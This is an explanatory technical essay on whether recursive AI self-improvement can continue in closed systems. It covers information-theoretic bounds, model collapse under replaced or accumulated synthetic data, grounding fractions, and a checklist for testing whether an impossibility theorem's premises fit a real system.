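# Closed-system assumptions behind impossibility results for recursive self-improvement

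## What the pessimistic results say and the terms they use

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system helps to build a better successor, which then helps to build the next. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every person at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

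In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy counts self-improvement as recursive only if the system also gets better at making improvements. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster, can rewrite its own source code. Yampolskiy guessed that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that the gains would stop after a few more passes. He also excluded purchased hardware, such as extra memory, which makes a system run better without making it better at improving itself. A system that designed a faster type of memory would qualify.

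Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement in 2015, but parts of the process have since become ordinary engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers, many of them on models that revise their own answers, train on data they generated or rewrite the software around them. It also cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude reportedly wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, though choosing which problems to work on remained a bottleneck. Only 60 of the surveyed papers deal with theory, limits or safety, and some of those contain proofs that particular forms of self-improvement cannot continue indefinitely. Each proof applies to systems that fit its premises. The premises often describe a learner that receives nothing new after it starts, so applying the proof to an actual system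 requires knowing what that system takes in.

### Yampolskiy's list of arguments

Yampolskiy gathered arguments against unlimited self-improvement from computer science, logic and physics. The main ones are these:

- Some tasks leave nothing to improve. Researchers have solved checkers completely, and a program that plays it perfectly cannot play it better. Other problems have no solution at any level of intelligence.
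- Hard problem classes stay hard. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP the class whose solutions it can check quickly. If the two differ, as most specialists believe, some problems will allow only approximate solutions, and Yampolskiy expected better approximations to come from more hardware and not from more intelligence.
- Physics limits how fast and how cheaply any machine can compute, although present machines are far from the ceiling.
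- A program that receives no input gains little knowledge. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that the complexity of the nth version grows no faster than the logarithm of n.
- No general test can pick out the better program. Even between two familiar programs the choice may be unclear, if one is better at chess and the other at poker.
- Errors accumulate. Bugs that do no immediate harm are hard to detect, and they can build on one another from generation to generation until the software fails.
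- An agent that could produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Suppose that a program cannot solve some problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was a step towards the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Mahoney (2008) had raised the question earlier in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list in which he asked for a simulated environment where agents raise their own intelligence. He wrote that the agents "have to figure it out for themselves," and he excluded both agents that receive external information on how to improve and genetic algorithms, in which an external fitness test selects among random variants.

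His logarithmic bound for such an agent uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Reproducing the nth version of a self-rewriting program requires only the first version and the number n. One runs the first version, then runs each output in turn, and stops at the nth step. Writing n takes about log₂ n binary digits, so a million rewrites add about 20 bits to the description.

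Yampolskiy also repeats a shorter version of the claim, that no machine can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, which is slightly too strong. *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a counterexample from Peter de Blanc, in which a machine copies itself and raises a stored model number by one each time. The machine has infinitely many distinct descendants, but only finitely many programs are as short as its description, so some descendants must be more complex. The LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* gives the accurate bound, which is that a program's output can exceed the program in complexity by at most a constant.

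Newer work turns many of these arguments into theorems or measurements. Chen and colleagues group the literature on limits by method into computability theory, growth dynamics, economics and information theory. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) returns to the problem of recognising the better program and proves that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The hardware argument is now partly an economic one about whether more research labour can make up for scarce computing power.

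The argument about missing input has taken several forms. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) shows that a model trained only to reproduce its own output has no direction in which to improve. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the data's source. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which the gain from each round of such training shrinks, and notes that new outside data can raise that gain again.

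### Four inputs, and what "closed" means

A learning system can take in four things after it starts. Data are observations, such as text, sensor readings or experimental results. Computing power is the hardware the system trains and runs on. Tasks are the problems it practises on or that people use to judge it. Feedback is any signal of whether an attempt succeeded, such as a failed software test or a user's complaint.

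In the strict sense, a closed system is a learner that receives nothing from outside after it starts: no data, no correctness signal and no added hardware. It may still face new tasks if it invents them. A system can be closed in one respect and open in another, so the word "closed" means little unless one specifies whether the system is closed to data, closed to feedback or limited to fixed hardware.

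A chess program that learns by playing against itself, for example, can generate all of its own games, so it needs no data from human play, and its task never changes. It is still open to feedback, because the rules of chess determine who won, however the program evaluated the position. Zenil and colleagues make the same point about mathematics. A model may write both the conjectures and the candidate proofs, while a proof checker rejects invalid derivations regardless of the model's confidence. A proof checker is a verifier, a procedure that judges a candidate answer by a standard the model does not control.

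Other combinations are possible. The agent in Schmidhuber's *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009) has limited hardware but must deal with arbitrary problems in arbitrary environments, so it is closed to added computing power and open to tasks. Conversely, a company could install new chips every month and use them to train a model only on the model's own unfiltered text. That model would be open to computing power and closed to data and feedback.

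Data or feedback is external if the system did not compute it from its own current state. A score that a model assigns to its own answers from its own probabilities or judgement, usually called self-reward, is therefore not external. Li and colleagues count a frozen judge as an external signal, even if it is a language model, as long as it does not change along with the model in training.

For the same reason, a system can be autonomous from humans without being isolated from the world. Yampolskiy asked in 2015 whether self-improvement could take place inside an isolated system or needed contact with the internet, people or other AI agents, and left the question open. Zenil and colleagues distinguish autonomy from isolation. They call a system operationally autonomous if it needs less human labour, and computationally autonomous if it writes code or schedules its own searches. Such a system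 can still get outside evidence. For example, an automated scientist could read instruments, query databases and run experiments with hardly any human help. They call a loop "epistemically closed" to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness.

Human involvement does not guarantee openness. If a person starts every training run but never checks an output, the loop is still closed to feedback. Zenil and colleagues add that even a large amount of real data does little to correct a model if it repeats what the model already represents.

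### The mathematical terms

Entropy measures uncertainty, usually in bits. If a ball is equally likely to be under any of eight cups, its position has an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. For outcomes with probabilities qᵢ, the formula is H(q) = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

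Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y. If a ball is equally likely to be under any of eight cups, numbered 1 to 8, there are 3 bits of uncertainty about its location. A truthful hint about whether it is in the lower or upper half leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the hint supplies 1 bit. Repeating that hint adds no information, but a new hint about whether the cup's number is odd or even supplies another bit.

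Li and colleagues define open and closed training using X, the structure that the model should learn; D, its data; and S, a further signal that influences training. The training loop is information-open if I(X;S | D) > 0, which means that S carries information about X beyond what D contains. It is information-closed if the trained model depends on X only through D. If D is the first hint, the loop stays closed when S repeats that hint and becomes open when S is the odd-or-even hint.

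Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model distribution q departs from a reference distribution p. The formula is D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero only when p and q are equal. If a coin is fair and a model gives heads a probability of 90%, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the model treats it as fair, the divergence is about 0.53 bits, so the order of the two distributions matters. If a model gives tails zero probability and the coin sometimes lands tails, the divergence is infinite.

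A worst-case bound concerns the hardest problem in a class, while an average-case result depends on how often each problem occurs. The problems and their frequencies together are called the task distribution. Suppose a clerk looks for a name in an unsorted list of 1,000, reading from the top. In the worst case, the name comes last and the clerk reads 1,000 entries. If every position is equally likely, the average is about 500. If nine searches in ten are for one of the first ten names and the rest are spread evenly over the others, the average falls to about 56, but the worst case is still 1,000. The worst-case bound guarantees that no search takes more than 1,000 entries. However, a worst-case proof that problems are hard shows only that at least one problem in the class is that hard, and the problems met in practice may be easier.

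Sample complexity is the number of observations that a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. For example, it takes about 400 flips to estimate a roughly fair coin's probability of heads to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 10,000 to estimate it to within one percentage point with the same confidence.

Regret is the reward that a learner loses by having to learn through acting, compared with acting optimally from the start. For example, suppose one slot machine pays out one coin on 60% of plays and another pays out one coin on 40%. A player who tries each machine 50 times and then settles on the better one loses an average of 0.2 coins on each of the 50 plays on the worse machine. The expected regret is 10 coins, however long the player continues afterwards.

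A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program answers it correctly, and in finite time, for every input. Whether a given program halts within 1,000 steps is decidable, since one can run it for 1,000 steps and check. Without the step limit, the question is undecidable, and the score in Moser and colleagues' theorem depends on a question that also has no such limit. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all programs, but one can still tell that a program whose only instruction is to print the number 1 will halt.

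## How to check whether a result applies to a system

For an impossibility theorem to matter to a real system, its premises must fit the system and its conclusion must concern the kind of improvement in question. Five questions, asked in order, check both:

1. What does the theorem hold fixed?
2. Does it cover every problem, at least one problem, or an average over problems?
3. What does it count as improvement?
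4. Does it limit the end state, the speed or the certainty of improvement?
5. Does the system meet each premise?

### Reading the theorem

The usual error with the first question is to assume that a word in a paper's title, such as "closed" or "self-training", describes one's own system. Research on model collapse, the loss of diversity or accuracy in models trained on earlier models' output, shows how much such a word can leave unstated. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that many prominent papers assume that developers delete all their data after each generation and train the next model only on its predecessor's output. They consider this unrealistic, because AI companies have been adding synthetic data to a growing stock of real data.

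Changing that one premise can reverse the result. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies training in which old data accumulate. It proves that, under standard statistical assumptions and with large enough samples, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast, so keeping the old data is not enough to rule out collapse.

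Whether a result applies also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Schaul (2024) argues in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if it has informative feedback that matches the goal, broad enough experience and sufficient resources. His example is a sealed system that contains a proof checker, a list of conjectures and an agent that earns a point for each new proof the checker verifies. The agent receives verdicts it does not control, so a theorem about learners with no correctness signal does not apply to it, even though the system as a whole is isolated.

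On the second question, people tend to read "some problems" as "most problems". Earlier researchers had proved that every language model must give false answers on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that the probability of such an error can be made arbitrarily small, given a suitable algorithm, enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. The two results are compatible. For example, a program that fails on exactly one binary string of each length fails on infinitely many strings, but if its users send random 100-bit strings, it fails about once in 10³⁰ uses.

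The third question matters because a system can get worse by one measure and better by another. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment they discuss, an image generator's error score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Another group concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped growing.

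Measures of information are especially easy to confuse with measures of skill. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength using only the rules and a learning algorithm, with no human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that classical information theory implies AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules and the algorithm have short descriptions and everything else can be computed from them. A program can therefore become much better at a game even under a cap on algorithmic complexity, such as Mahoney's logarithmic bound.

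The fourth question separates limits on the end state, on speed, and on certainty. A perfect checkers program cannot improve, but this limits only the end state, not how soon a program reaches it. A minimum number of observations limits speed, but a learner with enough time may still reach any level. Other theorems limit only how certain anyone can be that a change is an improvement, and the usual mistake is to conclude from them that improvement is impossible. For example, *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that an agent with limited resources cannot in general certify that it, or a successor it has built, meets a definition of general intelligence that covers unseen tasks. The same agent may still get better at the tasks that people observe. Moser and colleagues likewise state that their theorems about acceptance gates, the procedures that decide whether to keep a change, "do not imply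 that self-improvement cannot occur".

### Checking the system against the premises

The fifth question requires checking each premise separately, because a single false premise means the proof doesn't apply. The usual error is to accept a premise because it sounds like a description of the system. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies this error in a paper by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who claimed to have proved that no feasible amount of computing could produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. Their informal argument concerned data on how people behave in various situations. Their proof, however, required a learner that could handle any data source a computer can sample efficiently, including sources that scramble their output with a cryptographic function and so have far less structure than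 human behaviour.

Guerzhoy also used a quick test that works on other proofs. He replaced "human-like intelligence" in the argument with "classifying the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled images. The mathematics still worked without changes, so the proof would also have ruled out a task that computers already perform. If an argument implies that something is impossible when it already exists, at least one of the argument's premises does not describe the real world.

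A false premise does not make the conclusion false. Guerzhoy claimed only that nobody had proved human-like intelligence unlearnable, and did not claim to have shown that it is learnable. A system that no known theorem covers can still stop improving for some other reason.

Whether a premise holds can depend on the period considered. A laboratory's hardware is fixed during an overnight experiment, but probably not over three years. It helps to list all the data, feedback, hardware and tasks that entered the system during that period. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes reporting two figures with any self-improvement result, one for what the loop amplified and one for what it imported. If most of the gain came from imports, a theorem about isolated learners may be correct but have little bearing on the system.

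### A secret key in four situations

Suppose a program must find a secret key of 20 binary digits, drawn uniformly at random from 1,048,576 possibilities. Its uncertainty about the key is 20 bits. The program may rewrite itself any number of times, but its success depends on what else it has access to.

With no evidence about the key, any guess has one chance in 1,048,576 of being right. Faster hardware and cleverer successors don't improve those odds, because they add no information about the key. Guerzhoy mentions a practical equivalent, in which a program cannot learn to predict the output of a one-time pad (a cipher that uses a random key once) if the pad is secret and missing from the training data.

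The five questions show how narrow this small impossibility theorem is. It assumes that the program gets no evidence about the key. It bounds the average chance of success over all keys, not the chance for each key, because a program that always guesses twenty zeros is right whenever that is the key. It defines improvement as a higher probability of a correct guess, and it limits the final result however long the program runs. Its premises fail if somebody leaks a digit, or if people choose their own keys and favour certain patterns. But one leaked digit raises the chance only to one in 524,288, so a premise can fail without changing the bound much.

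Now suppose somebody publishes a hash of the key, the output of a public function that scrambles its input. If the function is one-to-one, only one key produces that hash. The program can hash candidates until one matches, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average. At a million hashes per second, it finishes in about a second at most. The hash contained all 20 bits from the start, so only computation limits the program. A published hash would also identify a 128-bit key, but trying every candidate at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

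Processing the hash cannot add information about the key, but the program does not need any more. Zenil and colleagues make this point with a search for a single 1 hidden in a list of zeros, and calculate how much a learner knows on average after inspecting part of it. For the 20-bit key, their formula gives an average of 10.5 bits once the program has tested half the candidates. Half of the time it has found the key and knows all 20 bits, and otherwise it has ruled out half the possibilities and gained 1 bit. Finzi and colleagues explain that Shannon's measure of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the key from the hash.

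If the program has no hash but can submit candidates to a checker that returns "yes" for the correct one and "no" for the rest, the search still takes about 524,000 tries on average, but the program can't run the test on its own hardware. If the checker takes one second per answer, the search takes about six days, however fast the program's computer is. The number of queries is the binding limit. Nearly every answer is "no" and eliminates one candidate, so the first answer gives only about 0.00002 bits of information on average.

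A teacher who answers parity questions is far more useful. The program names some of the 20 positions in the key, and the teacher says whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. Asking about one position at a time reveals one digit per question, so 20 questions are enough. No strategy can guarantee success with 19 yes-or-no answers, because there are only 524,288 possible patterns of answers and some keys would have to share a pattern. The choice of questions also matters, since a program that picks positions at random needs about 22 questions on average. The number of queries still limits the program, but each good question yields a whole bit, and at one second per answer the program finishes in 20 seconds instead of six days.

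Rewriting its own code would help the program most when it has the hash, because faster code shortens the search. With the teacher, a better program might save a couple of questions. With the checker, the program can avoid repeating candidates, but beyond that it needs a faster or more informative checker. With no evidence, it needs some source of information about the key.

### Premises of the main results

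A reader can make the same comparison for the main families of results about self-improvement. For most of them, a specific observation would show that a system does not meet the premise.

| Family of results | Premise | Conclusion | Observation that would show the premise false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic growth in complexity | A program rewrites itself without any input | The complexity of the nth version grows no faster than log n | The current version contains measurements or test results that arrived after the start |
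| Self-imitation | The successor learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output | The best possible successor is a copy | A filter, reward or test favours some outputs over others |
| Model collapse | A finite sample of the last model's output replaces all earlier data | Diversity falls over the generations | Developers keep the original data or add new data |
| Data processing | The trained model depends on the source only through a fixed set of data | Training adds no information about the source | A later signal reduces uncertainty about the source |
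| Self-reward | The model learns only by scoring samples of its own answers | The rarer good answers are at the start, the more samples it needs | People or tools supply good answers that the model almost never produces |
| Physical limits | The machine obeys known physics | Computing has a maximum speed and efficiency | None is likely, but present hardware is far below the maximum |
| Fixed hardware | The stock of chips stays the same, and research labour cannot replace it | Software progress slows | New chips enter service, or extra labour keeps up the pace without them |
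| Solved tasks | The task never changes and has a perfect solution | Improvement stops at perfection | The system receives new tasks or invents them |
| Hard problem classes | The system must solve every problem in the class exactly | No fast method exists, if P and NP differ | The problems it meets have structure that a fast method can use, or approximate answers are good enough |
| Averages over all problems | Every possible problem is equally likely | No learning method is better than another on average | One method consistently does better on new problems from the same source |
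| Sample complexity and regret | The learner knows only that its environment belongs to a certain class and must learn the rest by acting | It needs a minimum number of observations or loses a minimum amount of reward | Records, a simulator or a teacher provide some of the missing knowledge |
| Undecidability | One automatic gate must judge every possible program by its unlimited behaviour | The gate accepts a change that is not an improvement or rejects one that is | The gate only has to judge timed tests on a finite list of candidates, or a person makes the decision |
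| Accumulated errors | The gate tests changes indefinitely, with the same chance of error each time | Harmful changes eventually get through | The gate becomes stricter as the number of tests grows |

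## Training on a model's own output

The simplest kind of closed training uses only text or images that the model produced. The most general limit on it is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Other results describe the best successor that such training can produce and how small samples degrade the model over successive generations. How far these results apply depends on the update rule, which determines what data developers add to the training set in each generation and what they discard.

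### The data-processing inequality

Suppose Y carries information about X, and a procedure computes Z from Y without any other access to X. Then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so the procedure can lose information about X but cannot add any.

For example, a witness watches a fair coin land and writes down the result, making a mistake one time in ten. The note carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A clerk with the same error rate copies the note, so the copy is wrong 18% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. If a thousand clerks copied the note, a reader could compare the copies and be almost certain what it said. Together, the copies would carry about 0.53 bits but no more, because comparing them can't correct any mistake in the original note, though a second witness could add information.

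In self-training, X is whatever the model should learn about the world, Y is the current model, and Z is a successor trained on the current model's output. The successor can't hold more information about X than the current model does. If the current model has lost the facts about a rare disease, a successor trained only on its text can't recover them. The successor could recover them if developers kept the original medical records and trained it on those too, because it would then get information about X that didn't pass through Y.

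The inequality does not limit how well a model uses the information it has. A student who knows the rules of long division can make fewer mistakes with practice without learning a new rule, and a model may likewise improve by scoring its own answers.

### Why the best successor is a copy

Language models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the training data using the model's probabilities. Suppose that a successor q trains on an unlimited amount of output from its predecessor p. Its cross-entropy has two parts:

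−Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the predecessor, so training can reduce only the divergence D(p‖q). The logarithm ln x is never greater than x − 1, which gives, with natural logarithms,

D(p‖q) = −Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≥ Σ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ) = 0

The two sides are equal only if q and p are the same, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

Suppose a coin is fair but the predecessor gives heads a probability of 70%. A successor that also gives heads 70% has a cross-entropy of 0.88 bits per flip on the predecessor's output. A successor that gives the correct 50% has a worse cross-entropy of 1 bit, so training on that output moves it back towards 70%.

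Zenil (2026), in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*, argues that applying more computing power to the same objective only brings the successor model closer to the same optimum. Sampling noise may make the successor differ from its predecessor, but nothing in the objective makes that difference an improvement.

Filtering a model's outputs before training changes the distribution that its successor learns to match. If the model produces output x with probability p(x) and the filter gives x a weight w(x), the best successor reproduces p(x)w(x), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For example, suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly, and a filter keeps every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones. Correct answers then make up about 71% of the training set, and a successor that copied the set perfectly would be right equally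 often. The gain depends on how well the filter separates correct answers from wrong ones, and developers often use a verifier to do this.

### How resampling reduces diversity

Real training uses a finite sample, which makes even copying imperfect. One measure of a model's diversity is the probability that two of its outputs differ, 1 − Σ qᵢ², where qᵢ is the probability of output i. If the predecessor produces N outputs and the successor reproduces their frequencies exactly, then two outputs of the successor are two random draws, with replacement, from those N. With probability 1/N, both draws pick the same item and cannot differ. Otherwise they pick two separate outputs of the predecessor, which differ with probability equal to the predecessor's diversity. On average, each generation therefore multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/N.

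With N = 1,000 samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 693 generations, and about 37% remains after 1,000. With a million samples, 99.9% remains after 1,000 generations.

Rare outputs are more likely to be lost than these averages suggest. An output with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million. If it is absent, no successor that copies the sample will produce it.

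Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that without an outside source of data, the distribution converges with probability 1 to a single output. Which output survives is random, but the average frequency of each output across chains of models stays the same from one generation to the next. If the first model produces heads 70% of the time, 70% of chains end in all heads and 30% in all tails.

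A neural network does not copy sample frequencies exactly, and it can assign probability to outputs missing from the sample. The factor 1 − 1/N therefore describes only the loss from sampling, so a real model may lose diversity faster or more slowly.

### How Zenil's theorem changed

Developers often train models on a mix of new external data and a model's output. The grounding fraction, written g(t) here, is the share of the training update at generation t that comes from an external reference distribution. Versions of Zenil's paper from January 2026 claimed that a model collapses if g(t) falls to zero over time. Zenil argued that external data pull the model back towards the truth, and that random errors carry it away once this pull fades. He concluded that a fully autonomous intelligence explosion was mathematically incompatible with this kind of training.

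Later versions, including the one with Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, correct this claim. If the successor fits the mixture exactly, its distribution is

Q(t+1) = g(t)P + (1 − g(t))Q(t)

where P is the external distribution and Q(t) the current model. Subtracting P from both sides shows that each update multiplies the model's error by 1 − g(t). The error remaining after many updates is the product of these factors. As long as every g(t) is below 1, the product tends to zero exactly when the sum of the grounding fractions grows without limit. The grounding fraction can therefore vanish and still remove the whole error, if it vanishes slowly enough.

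The schedules 1/(t+2) and 1/(t+2)², both starting at t = 0, show the difference. Under 1/(t+2), the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and after T updates their product is 1/(T+1). Under 1/(t+2)², the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and the product is (T+2)/(2(T+1)), which approaches one half.

| Updates | Initial error left under 1/(t+2) | Initial error left under 1/(t+2)² |
|---|---|---|
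| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The squared fractions add up to only about 0.64, however long training continues. A single update with a grounding fraction of 1 would remove all of the error, but any schedule of fractions below 1 with a finite sum leaves some of it.

This calculation leaves out sampling error, and the revised paper also gives a condition on sample size. If the sample size N(t) changes between generations and no external data arrive, the remaining share of diversity is the product of the factors 1 − 1/N(t). This product stays above zero only if the sum of 1/N(t) is finite. A sample that starts at 1,000 and doubles each generation meets this condition and loses about 0.2% of diversity in total.

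Training still needs larger samples even with external data. If the external share follows the schedule 1/(t+2) and the sample stays fixed at 1,000, a training set contains on average about one external item by generation 1,000. If developers discard the older data, one item is too few to counteract the resampling noise. The noise disappears only if the number of external items per generation keeps growing, even as their share shrinks.

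When the grounding fraction and sample size stay constant, the result falls between recovery and collapse. Borkar proves that the long-run average of the models then matches the external source, but that each generation is noisier than a sample of real data. For example, suppose each generation trains on 1,000 coin flips, of which on average 10 come from a real fair coin and the rest from the previous model. In the long run, a model's estimate of the probability of heads will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if all the flips were real.

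### A test of closed and externally checked recursion

The revised paper includes an experiment with small programs. Zenil selected 48 hidden rules, each generating a string of 0s and 1s, from a collection of 11,250. Twelve came from each of four families, one of which consisted of repeating patterns. A search program received the first eight digits of a string and looked for a rule that fitted them. It then accepted one more digit as evidence in each of 14 cycles. In closed self-training, the program's current preferred rule supplied that digit. In the other two conditions, the true rule supplied it, either at a random position or at the position where the leading candidate rules disagreed most.

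| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on 64 further digits | Hidden rules found | Average cycles to find the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own rule | 53.8% | 1 of 48 | 14.7 |
| The true rule, at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 | 7.3 |
| The true rule, at the most uncertain position | 100% | 48 of 48 | 5.0 |

The averages in the last column count every failure as 15 cycles. In all three conditions the chosen rule agreed perfectly with the evidence that the program had accepted, so closed training's failure could not be detected from that agreement. Perfect agreement was to be expected in closed training, because a rule always matches the digits it produced.

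Identifying one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits, but eight binary digits supply at most 8. The externally checked programs received up to 14 more true digits, while the closed program received none. The experiment therefore shows that outside evidence helps when the starting evidence is too small. The gap between random and chosen positions shows that the choice of question also matters. The experiment does not measure how language models behave, and its external checks were always correct, which is rarely true of tests outside formal domains.

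### Replacing data and accumulating data

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that rare events vanished from the models' output and that the models' behaviour narrowed. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, associate the result with an update rule called Replace. Developers following this rule discard all earlier data, and the error can grow without limit.

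*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) tested another rule, called Accumulate, in which developers keep the original real data and all earlier synthetic data, and add the new output to them. Turgeman and Tirer report that the error then stays bounded. Each new batch is a smaller fraction of the growing dataset, so the sampling errors it adds shrink quickly enough that their sum stays finite.

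*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulating data cannot raise performance over the generations, even if it prevents collapse. Turgeman and Tirer calculate the effect for a model that estimates the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. If no real data arrive after the start, the average squared error of the estimated mean stays between its initial value and twice that value. With 20 real observations at the start and 10 synthetic ones added per round, this error rises by 74%.

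*When Models Don't Collapse* proves that accumulation can avoid collapse, but Turgeman and Tirer also point out that, for a fixed sample size, its guarantee covers only a limited number of rounds.

### Mixing in new real data

Data collected from the web usually contain both new human work and model output, often without labels for which is which. Turgeman and Tirer study this case under the Accumulate rule, where each round adds a batch of mixed real and synthetic observations and the model trains on all the data accumulated so far, without such labels. They prove that the model converges to the true distribution exactly when a sum over the rounds grows without limit. Each round's term is the fraction of the new batch that is real, multiplied by the batch's fraction of all the accumulated data.

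This resembles the condition in Zenil's revised paper, because each term measures how much new real data enters the whole training set. The same schedule can therefore succeed under one rule and fail under the other. In Zenil's mixture, g(t) is a share of the entire update, and 1/(t+2) is enough for convergence. Under accumulation with equal batches, the new batch is roughly 1/t of the accumulated data. If the real share of that batch is also 1/t, the terms shrink like 1/t² and some error remains. A real share of 1/ln(t+2) shrinks slowly enough for the model to converge.

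Any constant share of real data above zero is also enough for convergence, though it may take impractically long. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean falls at the same rate as with purely real data. At 90% synthetic, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99%, about 10¹⁵ times as much. The error may also rise before it falls. In the simulation with 20 starting observations and 90% synthetic data, it first rose by 25%. Detecting and removing the synthetic data would help most in such cases.

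Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using the same mixed and accumulated data. Whenever some of the new images were real, image quality stayed better than at the start. When all the new images were synthetic, quality never improved, but it did not deteriorate without limit. When the synthetic share was high, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

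*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows why a constant supply of real data may not be enough. It studies image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures step by step. Each generation trains on a fixed share of fresh real data mixed with output from the previous generation. Cutting the generating process short causes truncation error, which alone is enough to make the models drift away from the real data. Turgeman and Tirer's proof excludes this error because their model can represent the true distribution exactly.

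*Context Collapse* also cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop generalisation from improving. This can happen if the synthetic data contain a fixed error that adding more data does not reduce. In Turgeman and Tirer's setup, by contrast, the synthetic data improve as the model that produces them improves.

Collapse can affect which input variables a model uses, as well as its output. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) studies a procedure that discards apparently irrelevant variables before fitting the final model. Because its update rule reuses labels generated by earlier models, the procedure can discard variables that matter. Keeping a fixed share of real labels reduces the problem, and accumulating data can avoid it under suitable conditions.

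### Filtering the model's output

There is less evidence on filtering. *From Collapse to Improvement* noted in February 2026 that nobody had thoroughly evaluated how well filtering prevents collapse. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* reports one long run of R-Zero, a method in which one model writes questions and another learns to answer them. The run lasted 15 rounds and started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with about four billion parameters.

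R-Zero's update rule differs from the copying rules above because it rewards selected answers. The answering model produces several answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the label. A filter keeps a question only if roughly half of the answers agree with that label, which removes questions that seem too easy or too hard. The answering model then gets a reward when a new answer matches the label. Because the label comes from the model itself, the loop still receives no outside feedback, despite the filter.

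Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose until round 4, levelled off, and began to decline at round 9. The early gains do not conflict with the data-processing inequality, because a model can get better at using information it already has. To measure how much was new in each round, the researchers fitted a small language model to the previous round's questions and answers and checked how much worse it predicted the current round's. The difference reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked.

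The run does not separate the effects of wrong labels from those of repetitive questions, so it cannot show which caused the decline. The researchers propose either stopping once the measured gain stays low for two consecutive rounds or continuing with external data.

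## How much a model can gain from information it already has

R-Zero's answering model improved for four rounds without outside feedback. How much a model can gain this way depends on what it could already produce given enough attempts, and on how well it can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

### What computation adds to fixed information

The search for a hidden 1 that Zenil and colleagues describe shows how fixed information becomes available with effort. If the 1 is equally likely to be in any of n places, a learner starts with log₂ n bits of uncertainty. After inspecting b places it has obtained, on average,

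log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

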